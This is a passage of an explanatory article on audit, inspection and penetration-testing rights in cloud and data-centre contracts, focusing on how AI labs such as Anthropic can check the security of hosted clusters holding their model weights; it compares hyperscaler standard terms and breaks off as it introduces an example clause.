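# Audit, inspection and penetration-testing rights in cloud contracts, and what AI labs can obtain

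## Who runs a hosted AI cluster and what a customer may want to check

Audit, inspection and penetration-testing rights in a cloud contract let a customer check the security of computers it rents but does not run. An audit right lets the customer examine the provider's records, controls and staff, in person or through an auditor. An inspection right lets the customer visit the building where the service runs and look over the equipment. A penetration test is an authorized attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Banks have bargained over such terms for years. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, now have a similar interest because they rent computing power on a scale few of them could pay for alone.

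AI labs rent data center capacity from several kinds of company. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud providers, chiefly Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Fluidstack, are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. In colocation, the customer brings its own equipment and rents only space, power and cooling in another company's data center. An AI cluster is a large group of chips connected by a fast network so they can work on one job. Labs often take a dedicated cluster, which is reserved for one customer, though the provider may still own and run the machines.

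### The layers of a cluster

The lowest layer of a hosted cluster is the building, with its power supply, cooling, fences and guards. Whoever controls the building decides who can physically reach the machines. Tenants with AI models to protect have become more demanding about physical security. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Structuring the Next Generation of Data Centre Tenant Agreements* (2026) finds that leases now often devote a whole schedule to security, with requirements for biometric entry, anti-climb fencing, vehicle barriers and round-the-clock surveillance. It describes an arrangement in which the landlord is responsible for the physical environment and core infrastructure, and the tenant for its own servers and the models on them.

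The servers, storage and network make up the layer above the building. Installing them, swapping failed parts and disposing of old drives all require physical access to the hardware. Even when a customer owns the equipment, other people may handle it. Morgan Lewis' *Activating the Colo Model*, a law firm's guide to colocation agreements, lists "remote hands" among the extra services that customers buy, in which the landlord's technicians work on the customer's machines.

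Firmware is low-level software stored on a server's components that runs before the operating system starts. Most servers also contain a management controller, a small separate computer on the main board. A technician can use it to switch the server on or off, watch its screen and replace its firmware remotely, even while the main system is down. A person with the controller's password therefore has access at a lower level than anything the customer has installed. Hosts usually keep that password, even for bare metal, which means physical servers handed to one customer without the provider's virtualization layer (the software that divides a machine among several customers).

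The control plane is the set of systems the provider uses to create, manage and reach customers' machines. When a customer orders a thousand servers, the control plane picks them, connects them, loads their starting software and records who may log in. It can also wipe them or give them to someone else. One control plane commonly serves many customers, so a staff account with broad privileges on it may reach far more than one cluster.

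The tenant environment is the part that one customer controls and configures: its operating systems, user accounts, encryption keys, network rules, data and models. A lab can examine most of this without asking anyone. It needs the host's cooperation to examine anything beneath the tenant environment, and who the host is depends on the arrangement.

| Layer | Hyperscaler's cloud | Neocloud in a leased building | Colocation |
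|---|---|---|---|
| Building, power and guards | Hyperscaler or its landlord | Landlord | Landlord |
| Servers and network | Hyperscaler | Neocloud | Customer |
| Firmware and management controllers | Hyperscaler | Usually the neocloud | Customer |
| Control plane | Hyperscaler | Neocloud | Customer, if it builds one |
| Tenant environment | Customer | Customer | Customer |

The table shows the usual pattern, and real deals depart from it. In every deal, though, each layer depends on the ones below it, so a lab can configure its own environment perfectly and still lose its data to someone who controls the firmware.

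### Several companies behind one cluster

The River Bend campus in Louisiana shows how several companies can share these layers. Hut 8 (2025), which develops power and data center sites, announced that it would build the campus for the AI lab Anthropic and that Fluidstack would operate the clusters. The first stage has 245 megawatts of capacity for computing equipment. Fluidstack, not Anthropic, holds the lease, according to Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces $7 Billion Data Center Lease With Hut 8* (2025), a notice from Fluidstack's lawyers.

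Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the same structure at five sites. At each one, a company created for the project borrows money, builds and owns the data center, and leases it to Fluidstack, which then leases to Anthropic. Separately, AI XPV Platform borrows to buy racks of TPUs, Google's AI chips, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. So the company that runs the building's computing floor may own neither the building nor the chips.

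Who does what inside the data hall is less clear. Lockwood's public notes on the AI industry list Fluidstack as deploying and operating the chips, networks and storage, but with a question mark. Epoch AI's account of another of the sites, Lake Mariner in New York State, supports this guess, since Anthropic pays Fluidstack there for "deployment and operating services" as well as for capacity. Neither Hut 8's announcement nor Epoch AI's analysis specifies who holds the passwords to the management controllers, which is one of the more important facts for the cluster's security.

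Hut 8's side controls the gate, so only it can give an auditor the gate records. Fluidstack can give Anthropic a right to see those records only if it has obtained the same right from its landlord, an arrangement lawyers call flow-down. The leaseholder can also change. Google has agreed to support the rent at these sites, and at Lake Mariner it may take over the lease if Fluidstack stops paying. Google develops its own frontier models, so a default could make one of Anthropic's competitors the leaseholder of a building where Anthropic's models run.

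Other deals put the companies in a different order:

- At a campus in Kentucky, the developer TeraWulf leases to Anthropic directly, as Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf’s $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test* describes, although Fluidstack is the tenant at several other TeraWulf projects.
- In Texas, according to press reports that Slashdot's *Anthropic Signs $35 Billion Cloud Deal With Nvidia-Backed Lambda* (2026) summarizes, Hut 8 is developing the site and the neocloud Lambda will install Nvidia chips there for Anthropic's use.
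- SpaceX, which has an AI division of its own, rents Anthropic capacity in its Colossus clusters. Willison (2026) quotes the company's filing for its stock market listing, which puts the price at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and lets either party leave on 90 days' notice.

Sometimes outsiders cannot even identify the customer. On December 1, 2026, Hut 8 (2026) announced an 18-year, $7.2 billion lease under a headline that describes the tenant only as a developer of frontier AI models. Most contracts between labs and hyperscalers are unpublished too, so outsiders can seldom tell what a lab may check.

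### Why model weights raise the stakes

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them has the model. A lab can't cancel stolen weights the way a bank cancels stolen cards. It can train a new model at great expense, but the thief can still run the old one without the lab's safeguards. Copying also leaves the original in place, so the lab may not notice the theft. Anthropic's policy proposals for governments treat theft of weights as a matter of public safety, defining a "critical safety incident" to include unauthorized copying of a model's weights or malicious changes to them (Anthropic, 2026).

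A model's weights must be on the machines that run it, and the host's staff can reach those machines. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, concluded that a lab's weights are at most as secure as its compute providers. The policy in question, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is a public set of safety commitments that at the time promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all host Claude. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, its staff would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. Technical defenses against a machine's owner exist, and Anthropic has written about them, but Habryka believed that most were not yet standard practice in data centers.

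Anthropic disputed the charge. Its deputy chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, said that the company applies the same protections in every cloud environment, without exceptions, and that he could not discuss particular partners. Another employee wrote that the policy did not cover the scenario and doubted that executives at these companies would approve such a theft. Habryka agreed that it was unlikely, and guessed that there was about a 6% chance that any of the three would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. They also disagreed about who counts as having access. Anthropic's side counted people with permission to handle weights, and thought that few of them worked for its partners, while Habryka counted everyone who can get to a machine that processes the weights, which he put at 2,000 to 3,000 people.

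Anthropic's later documents leave part of this gap open. Its February 2026 risk report lists physical attacks and compromise of cloud infrastructure among the threats Anthropic plans for, but places "sophisticated insiders" out of scope. The report defines these as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access, and does not specify who employs them. It also describes controls such as limits on how fast data can leave a sensitive network and a rule that a second employee must approve access to weights. These measures are sensible, and most apply within the tenant environment. Some depend on the cloud provider's infrastructure. For example, the restriction on where staff can store weights works through the provider's own policy tools, so it is only as sound as the provider's control plane.

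In October 2026, Anthropic added data center physical security and platform security to its public safety roadmap, saying that both matter more as its own data centers and bare-metal deployments grow. A lab that moves from a hyperscaler's cloud to bare metal in a leased data hall takes over work the hyperscaler used to do and has more companies to check.

### What an audit, an inspection and a test can each show

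Contracts often use "audit" loosely for all of these, so a customer, such as a lab worried that unauthorized people could get to its racks, has to check what the clause permits.

An audit relies on records and interviews, so it can uncover past events that a visit to the building would not. The auditor can compare the badges that open the data hall with the list of current employees, read a year of entry logs, ask for contractors' background checks and question the technician who handles failed drives. Morgan Lewis advises colocation customers to have audit rights, access controls and monitoring clearly defined in the contract, and Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner reports that leases now routinely let tenants audit where their data is located. However, an audit depends on records the provider keeps. If a technician props a side door open, the badge log's entries will be accurate but will omit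 anyone who walks through that door.

An inspection can reveal physical facts that the paperwork omits or gets wrong, such as a side door, a gap between the cage walls and the ceiling, a corridor shared with another tenant's staff, or serial numbers that don't match the inventory. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic could see camera footage or tamper-proof entry logs for the machines that run Claude. Even with both, he added, Anthropic could do little to confirm that the cameras covered the right servers or that the servers were where the host claimed. Checking this requires a site visit. But a visit lasts a day or two, the host usually knows the date, and an inspector can't see whether a server's firmware has been altered.

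A penetration test shows whether the defenses hold under attack. A tester may find a badly configured switch that joins the management network to the customers' network, even if the provider's diagrams show the two as separate and an inspector has seen separate cables. Testers also combine small faults that an auditor would list separately and rate as minor. Anthropic already runs simple automatic checks of this kind on its own infrastructure, to confirm that machines that should not be able to exchange traffic cannot do so. A customer needs the host's permission to test anything below the tenant environment. A clean result covers only the systems that the host agreed to include and the days that the test lasted, and it cannot show who entered the data hall in the past.

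### Assurance reports

Many customers use none of these rights and instead read an assurance report, which is an independent auditor's report or certificate that the provider shows to many customers. Two common ones are SOC 2, an accounting firm's report on a provider's controls (its safeguards and procedures), and ISO/IEC 27001, a certificate that an organization manages information security in line with an international standard. A reader of a SOC 2 report should look first at its type. Type 1 covers whether the provider had suitable controls in place on a given date. Type 2 also covers whether those controls worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months. For example, if the rule is that a departing employee's badge must be deactivated within a day, a Type 1 auditor confirms that the rule exists and is adequate, while a Type 2 auditor also picks a sample of people who left during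 the period and checks when each badge stopped working. Scope matters as much as type, because a neocloud's report may leave out the landlord's guards and gates, and the customer then needs the landlord's report too. Hyperscalers generally offer these documents in place of an audit by each customer, arguing that many separate visits would disrupt their work and put other customers' security at risk.

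## Why large cloud providers resist audits by individual customers

Amazon Web Services does not let customers tour its data centers. AWS explains in its public answers to compliance questions that the buildings host many customers, so a tour would bring an outsider physically close to all of them. Customers can take a digital tour instead and read auditors' reports. Providers and their lawyers have other objections, several of them good. But most of these objections arise because thousands of customers share buildings, machines and staff, whereas a frontier lab may rent a whole building.

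### Other customers and outside visitors

In a shared data center, the entry logs, repair tickets and staff access lists that an auditor needs cover every customer. They show which companies are there, when they expanded and what broke. If the provider blacks out the other customers' names, the auditor can't tell whether the log is complete. The provider also owes every customer the same confidentiality, and a right it grants to one will be hard to refuse the next. A bank that wins the right to inspect should therefore expect its competitors' auditors to inspect the building that houses its own servers.

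In 2017 the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes common rules for banks and their supervisors, asked for comments on draft recommendations about cloud outsourcing. One *Response to consultation on recommendations on outsourcing to cloud service providers*, by an unnamed respondent who sided with the banks, called on-site audits a "red-line" for most providers. It said this was because of the confidentiality of other customers' data and interference with the standard processes the service runs on.

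Visitors are also a security risk. Rahul Prabhakar, then in charge of financial services compliance at AWS for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said in *Heads in the cloud*, a 2017 article on the trade site Risk.net, that "a constant stream of people walking through our premises presents security risks." Each visitor learns the building's layout, the guards' routine and the address, which AWS keeps confidential. Even AWS employees need a business reason to enter and must specify which part of the building they need, and their permission expires. Outsiders need an approved employee to request access for them.

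This is a reason to limit visits, but not to forbid them. Independent auditors already review physical security at AWS's data centers for its SOC reports and several other certification programs, so the company has some way to deal with outsiders safely. But it resists a large number of auditors chosen by its customers.

A supplier of banking software added, in its own *Response to consultation*, that a visit would achieve little anyway, because nobody in a virtualized cloud can point to a rack and tell the customer that its data is there. The objection is fair for visits meant to locate data, but weaker for visits meant to check guards, doors and the disposal of old drives, which protect every customer in the building wherever their data is stored.

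### The number of customers and the cost

If a provider has 10,000 customers and each audits it for five days a year, the audits take 50,000 days in total. Spread over 250 working days, that means 200 audit teams on site every day. If each team has three people, the provider must escort 600 visitors a day, many of whom will want to question the same few engineers.

These figures are only illustrative, but some customers have asked for something close to this. SIFMA's *Cloud Outsourcing Issues and Considerations* (2024), written by a council of US financial firms and trade associations, recommends that providers give each financial customer and its regulators direct access to all key facilities at least once a year, on site or virtually. It recommends the same access to important subcontractors.

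The weak point in the arithmetic is the assumption that every customer would use the right to audit. An audit costs the customer money too, and most small firms have nobody qualified to carry one out. If one customer in a hundred did an audit, the provider would have two teams on site a day, probably in different buildings. The objection to giving every customer the right is therefore strong, but it is much weaker if the right is limited to the few customers likely to use it.

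Providers also resist audits because of the cost. In *Heads in the cloud*, Luke Scanlon, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, says that regular physical audits would be inefficient and costly for a provider with thousands of bank clients. The provider could bill the customer for escorts and staff time, but would find it harder to price the loss of an engineer who spends the week answering an auditor instead of fixing faults. According to Business Law Today's *SaaS Agreements* (2021), cloud providers defend non-negotiable contracts by saying that their services are shared and their margins lower. A single audit could easily cost more than the provider earns from a customer that pays a few thousand dollars a year.

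### A standard service

Hyperscalers can offer low prices because they build one service and sell it many times. Ahmed, writing from Microsoft, explains that potentially millions of customers share the same resources, which makes consistency extremely important to the business. Audits threaten that consistency because they lead to requests for changes. One customer's auditor may want the provider to keep logs for seven years, while another's may want it to delete them after one. The provider must either change the shared system for every customer or refuse and leave the audit finding open.

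Customers face the same difficulty when they ask to change what an assurance report covers. The banking-software supplier thought it highly unlikely that a customer could persuade a hyperscaler to change the scope of a certificate that serves thousands of others. Pinsent Masons' *Audit rights in outsourcing* confirms that suppliers often resist such requests, because a shared report saves them little work if they must renegotiate its contents with each large customer.

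However, this is an objection to changing the service, which an audit does not require. A contract can let the customer check whether the provider follows its own documented procedures without giving the customer a right to demand different ones.

### Findings and liability

Providers also resist audits because of what they might find, though they talk about this less. A written finding is evidence that the provider knew about a weakness, and anyone who sues after a later breach will ask for it. The customer may also leave over a bad finding. Charles Russell Speechlys' *Final Report on EBA Guidelines on outsourcing arrangements* lists security weaknesses among the grounds on which European rules expect a bank to be able to terminate its contract.

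The provider's best argument is that an audit could put its other customers at risk. An outside auditor who finds a flaw in a shared system knows how to attack every customer that uses it, and the provider may need weeks to fix the flaw. Confidentiality terms and an agreed period for repairs would remove much of this risk.

The rest of the providers' objection is that an audit can expose their failures, which is a good reason for customers to want one. McGillivray (2016), in *FedRAMP, Contracts, and the U.S. Federal Government's Move to Cloud Computing*, observed that a provider has little economic interest in telling a government agency that it has missed its service levels, particularly if the agency hasn't noticed. Providers presumably have just as little interest in disclosing that staff have stopped following a security procedure.

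### Bargaining power

Providers do not usually cite their own bargaining power as a reason for resisting audits, but others do. Pinsent Masons describes it as a difficulty for banks that want audit rights. SIFMA reports that providers find one-off clauses cumbersome to manage, and that what a financial firm obtains often depends on its leverage. A third *Response to consultation* from 2017 said that small customers have almost no chance of negotiating access to a provider's premises, though high-value customers might get it. A provider may be able to refuse a small customer simply because the customer has few alternatives.

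According to Charles Russell Speechlys, cloud providers told the EBA that standardized services, typically sold by monopolists, deserved lighter audit duties. It would be odd for providers to describe themselves as monopolists, and the EBA made no change in response.

The best evidence that bargaining power matters is that large providers made concessions to banks when European rules strengthened the banks' position. Dan Read, a lawyer quoted in Computer Weekly's *EBA outsourcing guidelines* (2019), thought that Amazon, Google and Microsoft would never accept customers turning up at their data centers all the time. But he said all three had added special terms for banks, including access for regulators, because they could not afford to lose the business once the rules required such terms. They made these concessions even though their data centers were as crowded, and visitors as risky, as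 before.

### What studies of negotiated contracts found

Academic research on these negotiations is thin, and the earliest of it is now history. Hon, Millard and Walden's *Negotiating Cloud Contracts* (2012) was the first in-depth study of how customers bargain over cloud terms. The authors drew on interviews with providers, customers and others in the market, and concentrated on cases where a customer had asked to change the standard contract. The most contested terms were:

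- the provider's liability
- service levels
- data protection and security
- termination
- the provider's freedom to change features
- intellectual property

That list does not name audit rights, though a customer would probably raise them under security. The study concluded that concessions won in large deals were likely to spread to standard terms. For audit rights, this has happened slowly at best, since twelve years later SIFMA still described small and medium-sized financial firms as being at a disadvantage.

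McGillivray tested whether a big enough customer can get the contract terms it wants by studying the US federal government, which was about to become one of the largest cloud buyers in the world. Using inspectors' reports and contracts that he obtained through freedom-of-information requests, he found that missing inspection and audit terms were "particularly widespread" in federal agencies' contracts. This was despite the agencies' size, a standard purchasing clause that obliges contractors to open their facilities and records to government inspection, and FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services.

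Often the agencies had not asked for audit terms. NASA accepted providers' standard terms, and none of the five contracts its inspectors reviewed came close to recommended practice. Officials at the Department of Energy believed FedRAMP did not apply to them. The department had also reported 44 cloud projects, but auditors found 130. Officials are unlikely to add cloud audit terms to a contract they don't recognize as a cloud contract. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's contracts with AWS and Deloitte were better. They covered security and service levels but left out the terms investigators would need for a forensic audit.

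The Environmental Protection Agency's contract let it visit the main contractor, but a subcontractor hosted the application elsewhere and had not granted the agency access. Anthropic could face the same problem at a Hut 8 site. Pinsent Masons describes this as a frequent difficulty for banks, whose direct supplier is often willing to grant full audit rights but can't get them from the underlying cloud provider. *Banking in the cloud* (Hon and Millard, 2017), a later study of negotiations between banks and providers, also identifies the layering of cloud services as a source of complications.

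In an early success, the Dutch central bank dealt directly with Microsoft in 2013 to make audit rights available in the Netherlands, according to the respondent who took the banks' side. A regulator can speak for many buyers at once and can stop them from buying if the provider refuses. AI labs have no such regulator, so each lab has to ask for audit rights itself and rely on its own size to get them.

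### The objections applied to a dedicated cluster

If one very large customer rents a dedicated cluster that fills a building, the objection about numbers no longer applies. One five-day audit a year would take up 2% of working days, and four five-day audits would take up 8%. The cost would also be small relative to the rent. SpaceX charges Anthropic $1.25 billion a month for capacity, so an audit costing $1 million would equal about 35 minutes' rent.

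Most of the confidentiality objection also disappears if the building houses only one customer. AWS refuses tours because its buildings host multiple customers. In a single-customer building, visitors would mainly put at risk the customer that sent them, which can judge that risk for itself. An inspection would also be more useful than in an ordinary cloud, because the customer would know which machines were its own. If the cluster occupies only one hall of a shared building, part of the objection still applies, because other customers use the same gate, corridors and loading dock. The provider could then escort visitors to the hall and remove other customers' entries from the gate records, though the auditor would have less confidence in the edited records.

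The argument that the service is the same for every customer also becomes weaker. Pinsent Masons advise financial firms that they can reasonably expect more tailored terms for a private cloud, which serves a single customer, than for a public one. A provider that has designed a building around one tenant's chips can't easily argue that it never makes exceptions for individual customers.

Three objections remain, and they concern the layers that a lab has most reason to worry about. The first concerns the control plane, which even a dedicated cluster will probably share with the hyperscaler's other customers. An auditor who examines the control plane, or the accounts that can operate it, sees systems that protect thousands of other companies, so the confidentiality objection still applies almost in full.

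Shared staff create a similar problem. The engineers who can access the lab's machines probably also work on other customers' machines, and their access records will show both. The provider could remove other customers' entries, but the lab would then have to trust it to do so honestly.

The risk of exposing trade secrets may be the hardest objection to answer. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and someone who inspects the racks may learn about the boards, cooling and network. A serious review of the firmware could require the provider's source code. Such knowledge is valuable to a lab that is building its own data centers, as Anthropic is, and Google competes with the labs it hosts. An independent firm acceptable to both sides could examine the designs and tell the lab only whether the protections work. The provider would still have to trust that firm, and the lab would have to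 accept its conclusions without seeing all the evidence.

The provider's worry about findings also remains, and probably grows, because a bad audit would now threaten a contract worth billions. Bargaining power is harder to predict. A lab that fills a building is the kind of high-value customer the 2017 respondent had in mind, and the provider may have no other tenant ready to replace it. But a lab that urgently needs chips and has few other sources may decide that an audit clause is not worth a delay.

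## The parts of an audit clause and the standard terms on offer

A provider can grant an audit right and then add conditions that make it almost useless, so even a lab with enough leverage to get an audit clause has to read all of it. The hyperscalers' standard terms are the usual starting point, and much of what they contain is there because of European privacy law.

### What GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, distinguishes controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, from processors, which handle it on a controller's behalf. A bank that keeps client records on Azure is a controller, and Microsoft is its processor. Article 28(3)(h) requires their contract to include an audit right. The processor must provide the information needed to show that it meets its duties under the article, and must allow and contribute to audits,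 including inspections, by the controller or an auditor the controller has mandated.

The article does not specify the notice period, the frequency or who pays, so providers set these terms themselves. All three hyperscalers direct customers to assurance reports first. Google's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* treats reading the reports as one way for a customer to "conduct an audit." Microsoft (2025) accepts further audit requests only if its reports and other documents cannot reasonably meet the customer's needs under data protection law.

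AWS gives the customer the weakest audit rights. The terms that AWS (2025) published for its European Sovereign Cloud, a separate cloud run by staff in the EU, recognize a right to audit and inspect. But the customer exercises it by instructing AWS to carry out the yearly audit that AWS already promises, with an auditor that AWS chooses and pays. The software company itemis criticized a similar clause in an older edition of AWS's general terms, contrasting it with contract wording that lets the customer select the auditor. The criticism seems fair, because the customer formally mandates the audit but can't choose who conducts it.

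GDPR protects personal data, and model weights are not ordinarily personal data. AWS's audit clause appears in an annex that defines customer data as personal data, so it doesn't cover weights. Google and Microsoft define customer data more broadly, but both tie the customer's own audit to the requirements of privacy law. A lab could still use these rights for servers that run its chatbot, because users' conversations contain personal data. Those servers also hold the weights, so an audit of their security would check part of the weights' protection, but the provider could refuse to answer questions that concern only the weights.

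### The standard terms compared

The Microsoft column below uses the April 2025 edition. Microsoft now lists a November 2026 edition as its latest, so a customer signing today should check the wording in that edition.

| Part | AWS, European Sovereign Cloud | Microsoft, April 2025 | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Customer instructs AWS to run its own yearly audit | Reports cannot reasonably meet the customer's legal needs | Privacy law requires an audit |
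| Scope | AWS's security measures, including data centers | Systems, facilities and documents relevant to the customer's data | Google's compliance with the addendum; both sides agree the details |
| Notice | None specified | "Reasonable" | Both sides agree a start date |
| Frequency | At least yearly | No number for customer audits | No number for customer audits |
| Auditor | Independent; AWS chooses | Independent, accredited outside firm | Customer or an independent auditor; Google may object |
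| Confidentiality | Report is AWS's confidential information | Reasonable confidentiality procedures | Both sides agree the controls |
| Cost | AWS pays | Customer pays, including for Microsoft's time | Customer pays its auditor; Google may charge its reasonable costs |
| Repairs | No duty in the audit clauses | Prompt cure of material failings | No duty in the audit clauses |
| Flow-down | Same duties for subprocessors that do the same processing | Includes subprocessors' systems and facilities | Passes on data protection duties where the law requires |
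| If the provider refuses | Customer may end the contract | No specific remedy in the audit clause | No specific remedy in the audit clauses |

Google's and Microsoft's terms are more generous than AWS's because they allow for an audit that the provider does not run. But both require the customer and provider to agree on scope and timing before the audit starts. Microsoft's terms also bar it from using this step to delay the audit unreasonably, though the customer would have to show that a delay was unreasonable.

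### Trigger and scope

The trigger is the condition that allows a customer to start an audit. A lab needs a routine trigger, such as a date each year, and another for a suspected incident. With only a routine trigger, a lab that suspects an intrusion in February may have to wait until its next audit in November. If the clause requires a confirmed breach, the provider can prevent an audit by not confirming the breach. Some customers also need a trigger for a regulator's demand. DORA, the EU's law on financial firms' technology, makes this trigger mandatory in certain contracts.

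None of the three sets of standard terms makes a suspected intrusion alone a trigger for an audit. A Microsoft customer could argue that last year's report can't be used to tell whether someone broke in last night. The customer would surely be right, but would have to win that argument while the evidence was getting older.

The scope of an audit clause should name both the layers and the sites it covers. A right to audit "the service" may leave out the management controllers, the control plane or the landlord's gate, and a right to audit "the provider's data centers" may leave out a building that the provider leases. Even if the clause covers every site, an auditor of a large cloud may visit only a sample, which might not include the one the lab uses. A lab with a dedicated cluster can avoid this by listing the building's address in the contract.

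The contract also needs a standard for the auditor to apply. Under both Microsoft's and Google's terms, customers agree in advance that the provider's security is appropriate to the risk to their data (in Microsoft's case, their personal data). Suppose an auditor finds two guards at a site where a lab would want ten. If the provider never promised ten, the auditor has found a weakness but not a breach of contract, and the provider need not fix it. A lab worried about spies therefore has to write its own security requirements into the contract for an audit to be of much use.

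### Notice, frequency and the choice of auditor

Notice gives the provider time to arrange escorts and protect other customers, but it also lets staff fix problems before the auditors arrive. A month may be reasonable for a routine review of documents, but it is far too long for a suspected break-in. Microsoft has given itself clearer terms than it gives its customers. An older edition of its customer agreement lets it check a customer's compliance at any time on 30 days' notice, whereas a customer that wants to audit Microsoft has to agree the timing first.

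A limit of one audit a year is reasonable for routine audits but not for incidents, because a lab that used its audit in March would have none left if something went wrong in June. Providers reasonably worry that a customer could call every minor fault an incident. To address this, the contract can require the customer to give its reasons in writing, without requiring it to prove an intrusion before anyone has investigated.

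Auditing firmware and AI chips requires specialist knowledge, so the choice of auditor matters. Microsoft's terms require an independent, accredited firm to carry out the audit, so a lab can't send its own engineers. An accounting firm may be good at sampling entry logs but know very little about management controllers. Google's terms let the customer conduct the audit itself or appoint an outside auditor. Google may object to an outside auditor that is unqualified, not independent, a competitor or otherwise clearly unsuitable, but the customer can then appoint another or do the audit itself.

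A provider with an unlimited veto can reject one firm after another until the customer gives up. It is better if both sides approve several firms when they sign the contract. That also saves time, since the firms can complete background checks and confidentiality agreements before the customer needs an audit.

### Confidentiality, cost and repairs

If the findings belong to the provider, the lab may be unable to show them to its board, its insurer or the police. It may also be unable to warn the building's landlord about a flaw in the landlord's own gate. Providers have good reason to keep a flaw secret until it is fixed, so a workable clause lists who may see the findings and sets a date after which the lab may share details of fixed flaws.

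Cost can block an audit too. Microsoft's terms make the customer pay for all the time Microsoft spends on the audit, with the fees agreed beforehand. Google must explain its fee in advance and base it on reasonable costs. Either fee would be small compared with the rent for a large cluster, so the delay from negotiating it is a bigger problem for a lab than the amount. A contract can set daily rates in advance and make the provider pay if the audit uncovers a serious failing.

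An audit is of little use if nobody has to fix the faults it finds. Microsoft must "promptly cure" any material non-compliance that a customer's audit finds, which is the strongest repair duty in the three sets of terms. But "promptly" sets no fixed deadline, and the two sides may disagree about what is material. For problems in Microsoft's own audit reports, the repair has to satisfy the auditor, whom Microsoft selected. A lab should ask for deadlines based on how serious the fault is, and for the right to check the repair.

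### Flow-down

A contract normally binds only the companies that sign it, so a lab needs flow-down terms that cover a landlord such as Hut 8, the firm that supplies guards and the firm that replaces failed drives. Each additional company means another contract that might omit the audit right.

GDPR requires a form of flow-down designed for subprocessors, the other companies that process personal data for the provider. AWS passes on its own duties to the extent that a subprocessor does the same kind of processing. Google defines subprocessors as third parties that process customer data. A landlord that supplies only a building, power and guards probably meets neither description. Flow-down terms written for privacy may therefore not cover the landlord's staff, even though they can open the door to the machines and are the people best placed to steal a server.

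Microsoft's clause is wider because Microsoft promises to make relevant facilities available even where a subprocessor uses them. One exception is a Purview product that scans data held in other companies' clouds. For that product, Microsoft excludes third-party computers and data centers from its audit commitments, and the other companies' standard data protection terms apply instead.

Subcontractors also change after the contract begins. PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Microsoft cut its notice for new subprocessors that support AI functions from six months to 30 days. Customers can disable the new subprocessor for up to six months after the notice. A customer that still objects may end the affected subscription without a penalty, but PPC Land notes that this could mean giving up an entire office suite. For a lab,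 it could mean moving a cluster. A safer clause bars a new subcontractor from starting work until it has accepted the same audit terms.

Google remains fully liable for what its subprocessors do, and AWS and Google both promise to bind their subprocessors by contract. These promises may let a customer sue after a theft, but they don't let it read the guard company's records beforehand.

### Refusal

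AWS's terms are unusually clear that if AWS declines a customer's request for a different audit, the customer may terminate the agreement in accordance with its terms. This remedy is useful to a company that can move its website in a month, but poor for a lab in the middle of a training run with no spare chips elsewhere. Leaving would hurt the lab immediately, and the provider might find another customer.

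To recover damages, the lab would have to prove what the refusal cost it, which is difficult when the provider is withholding the evidence. A liability cap may also limit any award to a fraction of the model's value. A lab has more use for remedies that produce access quickly, such as the right to withhold part of the rent or to ask an emergency arbitrator for an order within days.

### The Dutch government's audit rights over Microsoft

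A large customer can negotiate additions to the standard terms, as the Dutch central government did with Microsoft. In 2018 the government's own privacy assessment found that Microsoft Office ProPlus was collecting data about users and storing it in a US database in breach of GDPR. SLM, the government's strategic supplier management team for Microsoft, negotiated additional terms, which the two sides agreed in May 2019.

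Tweede Kamer's *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2019), a letter from two ministers to the lower house of parliament, announced improved audit rights, under which audits would take place every year and SLM would publish a summary of the findings. Rijksoverheid's *Memo* (2019) adds that SLM appoints the independent auditor and Microsoft must give the auditor access to its systems, facilities and documents as far as they concern the government's data. SLM put these terms in the top-level agreement, so no ministry could accidentally sign them away in a smaller contract.

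By April 2025, Microsoft's standard terms offered access to systems, facilities and documents in words similar to those of the Dutch government's deal. The deal's main advantages were a fixed yearly audit and a published summary. In 2019, Microsoft made the product changes available to business customers worldwide, but the additional contract terms applied only to central government bodies covered by SLM's agreement.

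Much of the checking concerned privacy, and some of it didn't require access to Microsoft's premises. The Government of the Netherlands (2019) assessed Windows 10 by analyzing the diagnostic data that computers sent to Microsoft. At the most restrictive setting, it found no high risks and four low ones, including a lack of control over other companies that process the data. In June 2019 SLM tested Microsoft's changes to Office and found them satisfactory.

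The consultancy Privacy Company has repeatedly carried out inspections since 2019 to check whether Microsoft was keeping its promises. Its *New DPIA for the Dutch government and universities on Microsoft Teams, OneDrive* reported six low privacy risks and no remaining known high risks for diagnostic data, which records how people use the software. That finding did not cover the content people share through Teams. Privacy Company also described the government's audit rights as effective.

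There is less evidence on security. SLM (2024) confirmed that the audits took place yearly. It also reported that an external auditor had checked whether Microsoft met the supplier requirements in the BIO, the Dutch government's information security baseline, and found all the relevant controls. SLM wrote this memo in response to a news story about American access to Dutch government email, so it had a reason to reassure readers. It did not specify whether the auditor visited a data center or tested how the controls had worked over time. A separate page, Rijksoverheid's *Onderzoeksrapport naar BIO Compliance Initiative template Microsoft Azure* (2024), covers the accounting firm EY's investigation of Microsoft's template for showing that Azure complies with the baseline.

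Wider doubts about the Dutch government's use of the cloud remained, even though it had good audit rights with one supplier. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Dark clouds are looming* (2025) examined whether three major cloud contracts protected digital sovereignty, business continuity and data integrity. The responsible state secretary accepted its main conclusion that the government's use of the cloud was a matter of concern and needed improvement.

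SLM has since widened its work. Digital Government's *SLM Microsoft, Google Cloud, AWS and EU CSPs* describes government-wide agreements with all three hyperscalers and with European providers, and explains that the government pools its knowledge and negotiating power. A lab negotiating alone can't do this, but it can copy the yearly audit, the choice of auditor and the rule that smaller contracts cannot weaken the main one.

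### A weak clause and a strong one

This invented clause looks like an audit right:

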